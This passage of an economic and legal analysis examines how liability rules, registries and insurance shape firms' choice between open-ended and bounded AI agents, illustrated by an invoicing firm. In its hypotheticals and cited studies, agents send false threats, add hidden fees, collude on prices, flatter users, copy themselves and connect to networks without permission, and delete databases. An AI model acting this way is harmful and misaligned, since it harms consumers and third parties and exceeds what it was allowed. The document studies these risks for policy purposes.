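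The developer may be the only party that can pay. Under the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from anyone's use of the model or a modified version. Victims could collect the full amount from any of the developers involved, and a developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. However, a $6 million loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe under the bill unless many people are killed or hurt or critical infrastructure fails. The bill would also give the developer a reason to make its models safer, but it would not give the individual any reason to limit the goal.

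### Deployers nobody can identify

A deployer may be able to pay for harm but be impossible to identify. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that economists should distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one who is judgment-proof. The difference affects which remedy works. Suppose the invoicing firm can pay for all the harm, which comes as many small losses, but victims can identify it only half the time. It keeps $100,000 with the open-ended agent and $95,000 with the bounded one. Doubling the damages whenever victims identify the firm makes up for the cases it escapes, and it then chooses the bounded agent. Doubling the damages would not change the choice of a firm that already could not pay them.

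Multiplying damages does not help if victims can never find the deployer, and agents make that more likely. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent with an unfamiliar version number approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

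Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identification problems. "Thin" identification links each AI action to a human responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They think earlier proposals, such as the identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* by Chan and colleagues (2024), could solve only the thin problem.

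Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate belonging to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could give other agents narrower permissions. Anybody who dealt with the A-corp could trace its acts to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the system voluntarily, so they also consider requiring it by law.

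For liability, the thin part seems more useful for now. Victims of a false demand could use a registry to find out whom to sue, and the registry could refuse to register a deployer without insurance. A registry would work best where other people have to accept what the agent does. A bank could refuse to open an account for an unregistered collector, and a court could refuse to enforce the collector's contracts. But an unregistered agent could still send a threatening email or break into a computer, and the people most likely to do harm have the least reason to register.

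Registration does not ensure that an A-corp can pay for the harm it causes. An A-corp with $50,000 has the same incentives as the subsidiary with $50,000, and its owners might escape liability by showing that they could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Registration would need to be combined with compulsory insurance or minimum assets.

The thick part relies on the agents' own interest in money. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems need resources, especially computing power, to achieve almost any goal. The agents running an A-corp would therefore avoid harm that might cost it damages, even if they did not care about the law. This legal use of the resource-seeking argument fits open-ended agents best. An agent told to maximise cash always has a use for more money, so the threat of losing some should always matter to it. A bounded agent that has nearly finished its list of invoices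 needs very little more, so a fine might not affect its behaviour. An A-corp could also still be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. If it had $50,000 and a chance to make far more by risky means, its AI managers would have the same reason as a human owner to ignore any damages above $50,000.

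## Harm that is spread thin or too large to insure

A firm may pay for very little of the harm its agent does, even if it is rich, insured and easy to find. Suppose the invoicing firm can pay every claim, but each victim loses so little that victims claim only a tenth of the harm. With the open-ended agent, the firm expects to pay $6,000 a year and keep $124,000. With the bounded one, it expects to pay $1,000 and keep $99,000, so it chooses the open-ended agent.

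Accurately priced insurance would not change this choice, because an insurer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would charge only $5,000 more for the open-ended agent. Trout and colleagues make the related point that diffuse harms to society are uninsurable because nobody can sue over them.

### Losses that courts seldom compensate

Recovering a mistaken $100 payment would often take the victim more than $100 worth of time and fees. Other victims have no claim however much they lose, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Suppose the freezer firm's agent wrongly switches off a fish wholesaler's freezer. The wholesaler can sue for the spoiled fish, but a restaurant that had ordered the fish and has to close for the evening generally can't sue for its lost profit, because the agent damaged nothing the restaurant owned.

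Courts worry that one accident can reduce the income of a long chain of suppliers, customers and employees, with no obvious place for liability to stop. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The Supreme Court of California held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to prevent purely financial losses. Economists add that one business's loss is often another's gain. If the restaurant's customers ate somewhere else, society lost less than the restaruant did, so making the freezer firm pay the whole lost profit would charge it for more than the harm to society. But a customer who pays by mistake and gets nothing in return is still worse off, even if someone else gains.

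Harm to a public resource is even harder to turn into a claim. If thousands of firms told their agents to maximise cash, each agent might file a lawsuit over every unpaid invoice, and everybody else would wait longer for a hearing. Each lawsuit could be lawful, and no single firm would cause a noticeable delay. Trout gives the example of American newsrooms, which declined partly because of online advertising and social media algorithms, and asks who could be sued for the decline. He concludes that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms" because it depends on tort law.

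### Class actions and public enforcement

In a class action, a few victims sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. This could raise the share of harm that the invoicing firm pays above the 60% needed to make it choose the bounded agent. But the firm's victims together lose only $60,000 a year. Lawyers who took a third would earn $20,000, probably less than the case would cost to run. If a developer sold the same agent to 1,000 such firms, the harm would be $60 million a year and the lawyers' share $20 million. Class actions are therefore a much greater threat to the developer of a popular agent than to a firm that uses one.

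American federal courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions the victims share outweigh their individual ones. Victims have a strong shared question if the developer built an instruction to maximise cash into every copy of the agent. A class action is harder to bring if each firm wrote its own instruction, or if the court must check whether each person owed the money. Customers may also have signed contracts that require individual arbitration, and American courts usually enforce them.

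Legislators can make small claims more worthwhile by increasing the damages. Successful antitrust plaintiffs, for example, can recover three times their loss. Tripling the damages in the invoice example would leave the firm with $112,000 from the open-ended agent and $97,000 from the bounded one. The firm would switch to the bounded agent only if the damages were more than six times the loss.

A public regulator does not have to wait for victims to sue. It can often demand a company's records before going to court, which gives it a better chance than victims have of finding the agent's instruction. When victims claim a tenth of the harm, the open-ended agent is worth $25,000 a year more to the firm. A regulator that caught a tenth of the firms using open-ended agents each year would have to fine each of them more than $250,000 to remove that advantage. Such a fine would be over four times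 the harm each agent does in a year, and a court might think it excessive.

### Whether maximising agents find harm that nobody claims

An agent told to maximise may be especially likely to find gains of this kind. Suppose the open-ended invoice agent can raise an extra $20,000 either by sending false threats or by adding a small, unexplained fee to every invoice. Each method does $30,000 of harm, but victims claim compensation for all of the harm from the threats and only a tenth of the harm from the fees. After paying claims, the firm loses $10,000 on the threats and makes $17,000 on the fees. An agent maximising cash after claims would choose the fees over the threats, while a bounded agent that can send only approved reminders would do neither.

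Pricing is a good place to look for evidence of thinly spread harm, because a small overcharge can affect many buyers. Sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to do so generally do not break American antitrust law, so the buyers may have no claim.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of AI agents set prices in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest that it cooperate with its competitor or avoid price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the emphasis on long-term profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning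 with a passage about avoiding price wars, its prices rose substantially, which suggests that this concern helped cause the high prices.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the period over which each agent was told to maximise its profit.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with a short horizon | About 0% |
| Two with a long horizon | 22% |
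| One with a long horizon, one with a short horizon | 10% |
| Two with unequal data about past prices | 7% |
| Three with a long horizon | 36% |
| Five with a long horizon | 3% |

The short-horizon agents still had open-ended goals, since they maximised profit with no upper limit. They priced competitively because they had little reason to give up sales now to keep prices high later. In this market, limiting the period over which the agents maximised profit prevented the harm without capping the profit they pursued.

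How a company sets up the agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of competitors' prices and chose a price every period. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they received summaries and updated their pricing plans only occasionally. An auditor who read only the agent's instructions could therefore misjudge the risk.

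None of these experiments included a seller told to reach a set profit and then stop. They show that maximising agents can find this kind of gain without anybody suggesting it, but they don't show that bounded agents would find it less often. Evidence from real markets lacks this comparison too. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, and Keppo and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors used it.

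The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. The experimental result for agents with unequal data gives this approach some support. But this approach limits only the data that pricing software can use, so a company could comply and still tell the software to maximise.

### One fault, thousands of claims

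Very large losses cause a different problem, because insurers may be unable to pay for them. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of AI deployments depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Three companies also supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A single court ruling that expanded liability could also increase claims against every insured deployer.

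Some of this risk is already under control. Each model provider offers several model families that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider.

Insurers normally make their total claims more predictable by covering many unrelated customers, but this does not work when the losses have a common cause. Xu and colleagues write customer *i*'s claims, *Y*ᵢ, as:

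*Y*ᵢ = (1 − *Z*) · *U*ᵢ + *Z* · *F*ᵢ

Here *U*ᵢ is the customer's claims in an ordinary year and *F*ᵢ is its claims in a year with a common fault. *Z* is 1 if the fault happens, which has probability *q*, and 0 if it does not. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

*q*(1 − *q*) · (E[*F*] − E[*U*])²

This expression does not include the number of customers, so adding more of them cannot remove the remaining risk. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms. Claims average $10,000 per firm in an ordinary year and $1 million per firm in a year with a common fault, which has a 1% chance of happening. The standard deviation of the average claim per firm, which measures how far it typically varies, is at least $98,500. It would be about $985 if the same losses struck each firm independently. The insurer expects claims of about $199 million a year, but a common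 fault would cost it $10 billion in a single year.

A stopping point might reduce the loss from the fault, though it would not prevent the fault. Suppose only a fifth of the bounded agents still have invoices to collect when the fault happens, while all the open-ended agents are at work. If idle agents do no harm, the average loss falls to $200,000 and the standard deviation to about $18,900. To reward stopping points, the insurer would have to consider how many agents were likely to be active, as well as which model each customer used.

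*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as a traditional condition for insuring a risk. Capping the money an agent can move meets this condition more directly than limiting its goal.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They compare this with the September 11 attacks, which cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects until the government intervened.

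### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies refused to build plants without protection from catastrophic losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, the government covers a third layer above that. Plant operators must carry insurance, and the system places liability on them so that suppliers do not each need separate cover for the same accident.

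Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that this system also made nuclear plants safer. Insurers employ engineers to inspect the plants, and the operators formed an institute that runs its own inspections and shares good practice. The institute once got two senior executives dismissed by telling their company's board about warnings the executives had ignored.

Trout proposes similar rules for AI. The developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, their liability would be capped, and victims could not sue anyone else. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase the amount at stake. He doubts that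 a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

That last effect may matter more for bounded agents than Trout allows. A developer could reduce its activity by refusing to sell agents for open-ended tasks, which is what supporters of bounded agents want. But making the developer exclusively liable would remove the deployer's incentive to restrict the agent's goal, except for ordinary harm, which ordinary law would still cover.

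### Whether a state backstop favours bounded agents

A state backstop is a government promise to pay for losses above a certain amount. No government is likely to offer one to a small invoicing firm, but the firm's figures show how a backstop would affect incentives. As in the section on deployers who cannot pay, suppose that each year the open-ended agent has a 1% chance of causing a $6 million loss and the bounded agent a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The firm pays for the first $1 million of any loss under strict liability.

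| Who pays for losses above $1 million | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, which has $6 million | $90,000 | $70,000 | Bounded |
| Nobody, because the firm has only $1 million | $90,000 | $120,000 | Open-ended |
| The state, free of charge | $90,000 | $120,000 | Open-ended |
| The state, for a flat fee of $25,000 | $65,000 | $95,000 | Open-ended |
| The state, for a fee equal to the expected cost | $90,000 | $70,000 | Bounded |

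A free state backstop removes the incentive to choose the bounded agent for a firm that could have paid the whole loss. It doesn't change the choice of a firm that could not have paid it all, although the victims are now compensated. A flat fee, like a single insurance premium, doesn't affect the choice because the firm pays the same amount for either agent. The backstop therefore gives firms a reason to choose the bounded agent only if the state charges more to cover the open-ended one.

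Existing schemes do not price risk this precisely. Trout and colleagues note that the American terrorism backstop is a subsidy and that there is evidence it has encouraged risk-taking. The nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit, but Trout points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the scheme set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could reduce the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

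Trout proposes a compulsory state scheme for AI disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Developers would pay a risk-based fee each time they trained a very large model. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, experts then do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

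He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fee based only on this measure would have much the same weakness as the nuclear fee. Two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same even if one sold only bounded agents and the other encouraged customers to maximise. The survey could ask about the two kinds of product separately, but the experts would have little evidence for their answers. The scheme would also need a clear trigger, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident".

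Even without a formal scheme, companies may expect the government to rescue them. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to abandoning an important industry or the victims of a disaster. Developers may therefore already have something like the free backstop in the table. If so, even a scheme with only roughly accurate prices could improve their incentives. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return for a backstop. It could also refuse to cover agents without stopping points, if officials could identify such agents.

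## What firms have done when liability or premiums rose

Real companies have more options than the invoicing firm, which has mostly had to choose between two agents. When their legal costs rose in the past, some companies redesigned their products, while others hired lawyers, rewrote contracts or left the market. The best evidence comes from medical devices, manufacturing and insurance. It gives some idea of how companies might treat an agent's goal, though the comparison is loose.

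### Liability and safer products

Higher liability could lead a manufacturer to spend more on research to make its products safer, or less because every new product might bring new lawsuits. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their spending on liability insurance to measure liability costs. At the average level of these costs, liability raised companies' research spending relative to their size by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative. The link was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were changing what they sold.

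This study compared different companies at one time, so some of the link could be due to reverse causation. A company that develops many new products may pay more for insurance because new products are risky.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, describe their earlier finding that medical-device patents fell when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, apparently because doctors who worried less about lawsuits had less use for devices that reduce risk. Deployers use agents much as doctors use devices, so an invoicing firm that expects to pay for harm its agent causes may start asking developers for bounded agents.

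*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, counting their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new products. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The fall was about half as large for competitors selling the same type, and applications for other types did not fall. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

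The new devices also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during litigation, and a smaller share still with those introduced afterwards. Defendants also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate how often its use led to death or injury.

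If AI developers behaved the same way, lawsuits over a debt-collection agent would delay its next version and probably make it safer, but leave the developer's other agents unchanged. A firm could then switch to one of those other agents and tell it to maximise cash.

Lawsuits can also discourage a quick redesign. Galasso and Luo note that a plaintiff may use a design change as evidence that the original was defective, though states differ on whether courts allow this. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. A developer might worry that adding a stopping point to its agent after a first lawsuit would give the plaintiff a reasonable alternative design to show the jury.

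Until 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of some medical devices report problems to an unpublished database, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Public reports were associated with more lawsuits, but additional hidden reports were not. Liability will therefore give deployers little incentive to prevent agent failures that only they know about.

Fear among customers can lead firms to change designs even without a change in the law. In late 2009 the news media reported that CT scanners had given some patients too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, a later study by the same economists, found that risk-mitigating technologies increased after the coverage, as did the number of new products. Customers who had read about false threats from collection agents might likewise ask for limits before any court required them. They would probably ask for limits on behaviour they could see,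 such as the number of messages.

Regulators can weaken the pressure from liability by shielding approved products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved to lighter review with types it did not. Severe problems did not become more common overall, and they became less common where companies faced more liability. Rogers explains in a Cato Institute summary that deregulation can improve safety by exposing companies to more litigation. This fits *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court protected devices that pass the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Immunity for certified AI agents could weaken the pressure from liability in the same way.

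### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability led some suppliers to withdraw from the medical implant market instead of redesigning their products. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money than Vitek. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers grew wary of selling to any implant maker, and a growing number stopped.

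Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents from American companies also fell relative to those from foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, so patients' fear of implants is less likely to explain the whole fall. The suppliers kept developing new polymers at much the same rate because implants were a small part of their business.

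In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped to design or make the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the value of any injuries the withdrawal prevented, so the figure is not the net loss to society.

Like DuPont, AI developers sell one general-purpose product to many industries. Suppose a developer earns $2,000 a year from the invoicing firm and expects to pay for 30% of the harm its agent does. It would pay $3,000 with the bounded agent and $18,000 with the open-ended one. The developer loses money either way, so unless it can raise its price, it may ban customers from using its agents for debt collection. A ban would be easier than reading every customer's instructions, but it would deprive firms of the bounded agent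 too. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, especially if harm is hard to predict and many of the companies that build on the supplier's product are too small to pay for the harm.

Contraceptives may be another example. Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report that concluded the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing new ones, partly because of liability costs.

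These findings are consistent with those of Viscusi and Moore. Companies seem to respond to moderate liability by improving products and to very high liability by dropping some of them. An agent developer that expects moderate liability costs has a reason to offer stopping points, but one that expects ruinous costs may not offer an agent at all.

### Drivers who let an insurer watch them

Car insurers have tested whether a discount changes how people drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it track their driving for a short time. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30% safer still while the insurer monitored them. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, the data covered more than a million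 customers between 2012 and 2016, and the monitored drivers made 30% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards.

The comparison with later periods suggests that much of the improvement ended when the monitoring did. The same might happen if an insurer checked an agent's instructions for only the first few months of a policy. The invoicing firm could tell its agent to stop after 60 days, earn the discount, and return to "maximise cash recovered" once the checks ended.

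Continuous monitoring should be easier for software than for drivers. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the San Francisco start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. But blocking actions only limits an agent's permissions, so a firm could buy this service and still give its agents open-ended goals.

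### Insurers as private regulators

Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers could encourage developers to behave responsibly by tying premiums to safety standards and certification. Trout and colleagues describe an earlier example of insurers promoting safety: in 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to study the fire risks of electrical equipment and certify products. In medicine, researchers used insurers' records of claims against anaesthetists to develop safety measures, which helped to reduce deaths and premiums.

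Nuclear power is probably the best evidence that insurers can judge risk. The discounts of up to about 40% mentioned earlier depend on inspectors' reports on each plant. Trout notes that the inspectors' ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. Later analysis of real accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers had very few claims to learn from, and insurers of AI agents are in the same position.

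The evidence from cyber insurance is more mixed. Insurers often discount premiums by up to 25% for customers with excellent security, such as reliable backups and two-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues also compare insurers' loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute the best insurers' results to how they chose customers, the security measures they required and the advice they gave.

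A low loss ratio doesn't prove that an insurer made its customers safer, because the insurer could also have charged more or attracted customers who were already careful. In a German survey cited by Trout and colleagues, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, but businesses that buy cyber insurance may also take security more seriously to begin with.

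The main sceptics are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They start from moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Trout cites them for examples of insurers that failed to control it, charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to complete checklists and hide information instead of becoming safer. They also argue that a deductible should not count as regulation by insurers, since it works by leaving part of the loss uninsured. Trout accepts that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can strongly affect behaviour.

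Trout thinks both sides have chosen real examples, and tries to identify when each outcome is likely. In his account, insurance reduces harm overall only if companies were taking too little care beforehand and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers make more effort with large commercial customers, because inspecting a small business costs too much relative to its premium. Specialised insurers, particularly mutuals, which their policyholders own, do better than general ones. Insurers also have a reason to investigate catastrophic risks in advance, whereas they can learn about smaller ones from claims.

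By these standards, the invoicing firm is a poor candidate for influence by insurers. It is a small business whose agent may cause many small losses, and it would probably buy cover from a general insurer. The law on agents is also unsettled, and Trout finds that insurers need stable law before they can price liability or invest in reducing it. His argument gives more reason to expect insurers to influence the developers of the most advanced models than a firm like this one.

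Insurers may not see the need yet. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Responses other than a more modest goal

If the invoicing firm expects to pay for all the harm its agent does, it could reduce this cost in several ways while still telling the agent to maximise cash.

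**Contracts.** AI providers often disclaim responsibility for their customers' losses, and the firm could do the same with its own customers. If a new clause in its sales contracts stopped customers from claiming compensation for half of the harm, the firm would keep $100,000 with the open-ended agent and $95,000 with the bounded one, so it would no longer have a reason to switch. But the clause would not bind people outside the contract. Patients sued the implant suppliers even though the suppliers had warned device makers that testing the implants was not the suppliers' responsibility.

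The firm could also ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay the firm's damages. This would give the developer a reason to care about the goal, and the developer might agree to pay only if the firm used approved instructions. An unconditional indemnity would remove the firm's incentive and leave the developer paying for a goal it did not choose.

Having a clerk sign every letter can prevent harm if the clerk checks them, and may help the firm in court even if the clerk doesn't read them. The jury in the Autopilot case assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, whom Tesla expected to supervise the car. Even a well-meaning clerk may stop checking carefully. Trout and colleagues list overreliance by human operators among the common risks of AI agents.

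In the invoice example, a proper check costs $15,000 a year and, under a negligence rule, leaves the firm with $115,000. Suppose the firm instead pays $3,000 for a clerk who only clicks "approve" and prevents no harm. It then has $127,000, minus $60,000 multiplied by the chance that a court finds it careless, so it does better with the clerk than with a proper check if that chance is below 20%. Under strict liability, the $3,000 would be wasted, because the firm would pay for the harm whoever had approved the letter.

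Replit and Railway tightened permissions in response to the two database deletions. Tighter permissions often cost less than giving up profitable work, so companies will probably also try them first when an open-ended agent causes harm.

Trout warns that liability insurers can save money by making claims harder to win instead of reducing harm. He cites research finding that employment insurers focused more on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits than on making workplaces fairer. Research on cyber insurance found that insurers helped customers hire lawyers who buried damaging information. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and he favours clearer and stricter liability partly because it leaves less to argue about.

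Companies can also try to change the law, as OpenAI did by supporting the Illinois bill described earlier, or buy evidence of good behaviour. Trout and colleagues report an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance services. Few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body, so their certificates may be weak evidence of good behaviour.

A firm may go uninsured because it drops its cover or because its insurer adds an exclusion. As in the earlier examples, this gives the firm a reason to choose the bounded agent only if it knows it is uninsured and has enough money to pay the damages.

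Most business leaders in the survey mentioned earlier had slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. This lowers the activity level, which may prevent harm, but a company that delays its agents for a year can still give them open-ended goals when it deploys them.

A firm could combine several of these responses, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions, adding a clause to its contracts and having a clerk sign the letters, all without changing the agent's instruction. Getting firms to choose a bounded goal is therefore harder than the comparison between two agents suggests, because they could choose the cheapest combination of these responses instead.

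### Whether a discount could outweigh the extra profit

The open-ended agent earns the invoicing firm $30,000 more than the bounded one. The table applies discounts from other kinds of insurance to the $60,000 premium for the open-ended agent. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurers try basing rates on individual cars’ data* reported the figure for drivers, which is the average saving among customers of the insurer Progressive who had earned a discount.

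| Kind of insurance | Discount | Saving on a $60,000 premium | Premium needed for a $30,000 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Up to about 40% | $24,000 | $75,000 |
| Cyber | Up to 25% | $15,000 | $120,000 |
| Monitored drivers | 10–15% | $6,000–$9,000 | $200,000–$300,000 |

None of these discounts is large enough to make the firm choose the bounded agent. The discounts would be large enough at the premiums in the last column, but the open-ended agent earns only $130,000 a year, so a firm paying $120,000 for insurance would have almost nothing left.

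The example also favors insurance as an incentive by setting the premium at nearly half of what the agent earns. If the premium were 5% of those earnings, or $6,500, a 40% discount would save the firm $2,600. That saving would change the firm's choice only if the open-ended agent's earnings exceeded the bounded agent's by less than $2,600.

Smaller discounts work when the safer behaviour takes little effort or money. Braking earlier is easy for a driver, which may be why monitoring had such a large effect. For the invoicing firm, hiring the clerk is the cheap change. Suppose the insurer gives a 40% discount to any firm that either hires such a clerk or uses the bounded agent, which would lower the invoicing firm's premium to $36,000.

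| Choice | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|
| Open-ended agent, full premium | $70,000 |
| Open-ended agent with the clerk, discounted premium | $79,000 |
| Bounded agent, discounted premium | $64,000 |

The discount pays for supervision but not for a more modest goal. The people who receive the letters still benefit from the clerk's checks.

AI insurers could offer larger discounts than insurers in other industries do. Every American nuclear plant needs a federal licence, so the most dangerous designs never reach the insurer, and the remaining differences in risk may be fairly small. Of the two invoice agents, the bounded one has one-sixth the expected harm. An insurer that could measure this would charge 83% less for it, a far larger discount than the firm needs to choose the bounded agent.

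Premiums can also rise quickly after a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of terrorism cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. A rise that large would make the open-ended invoice agent too expensive to insure, and the bounded one too if the insurer charged both the same rate.
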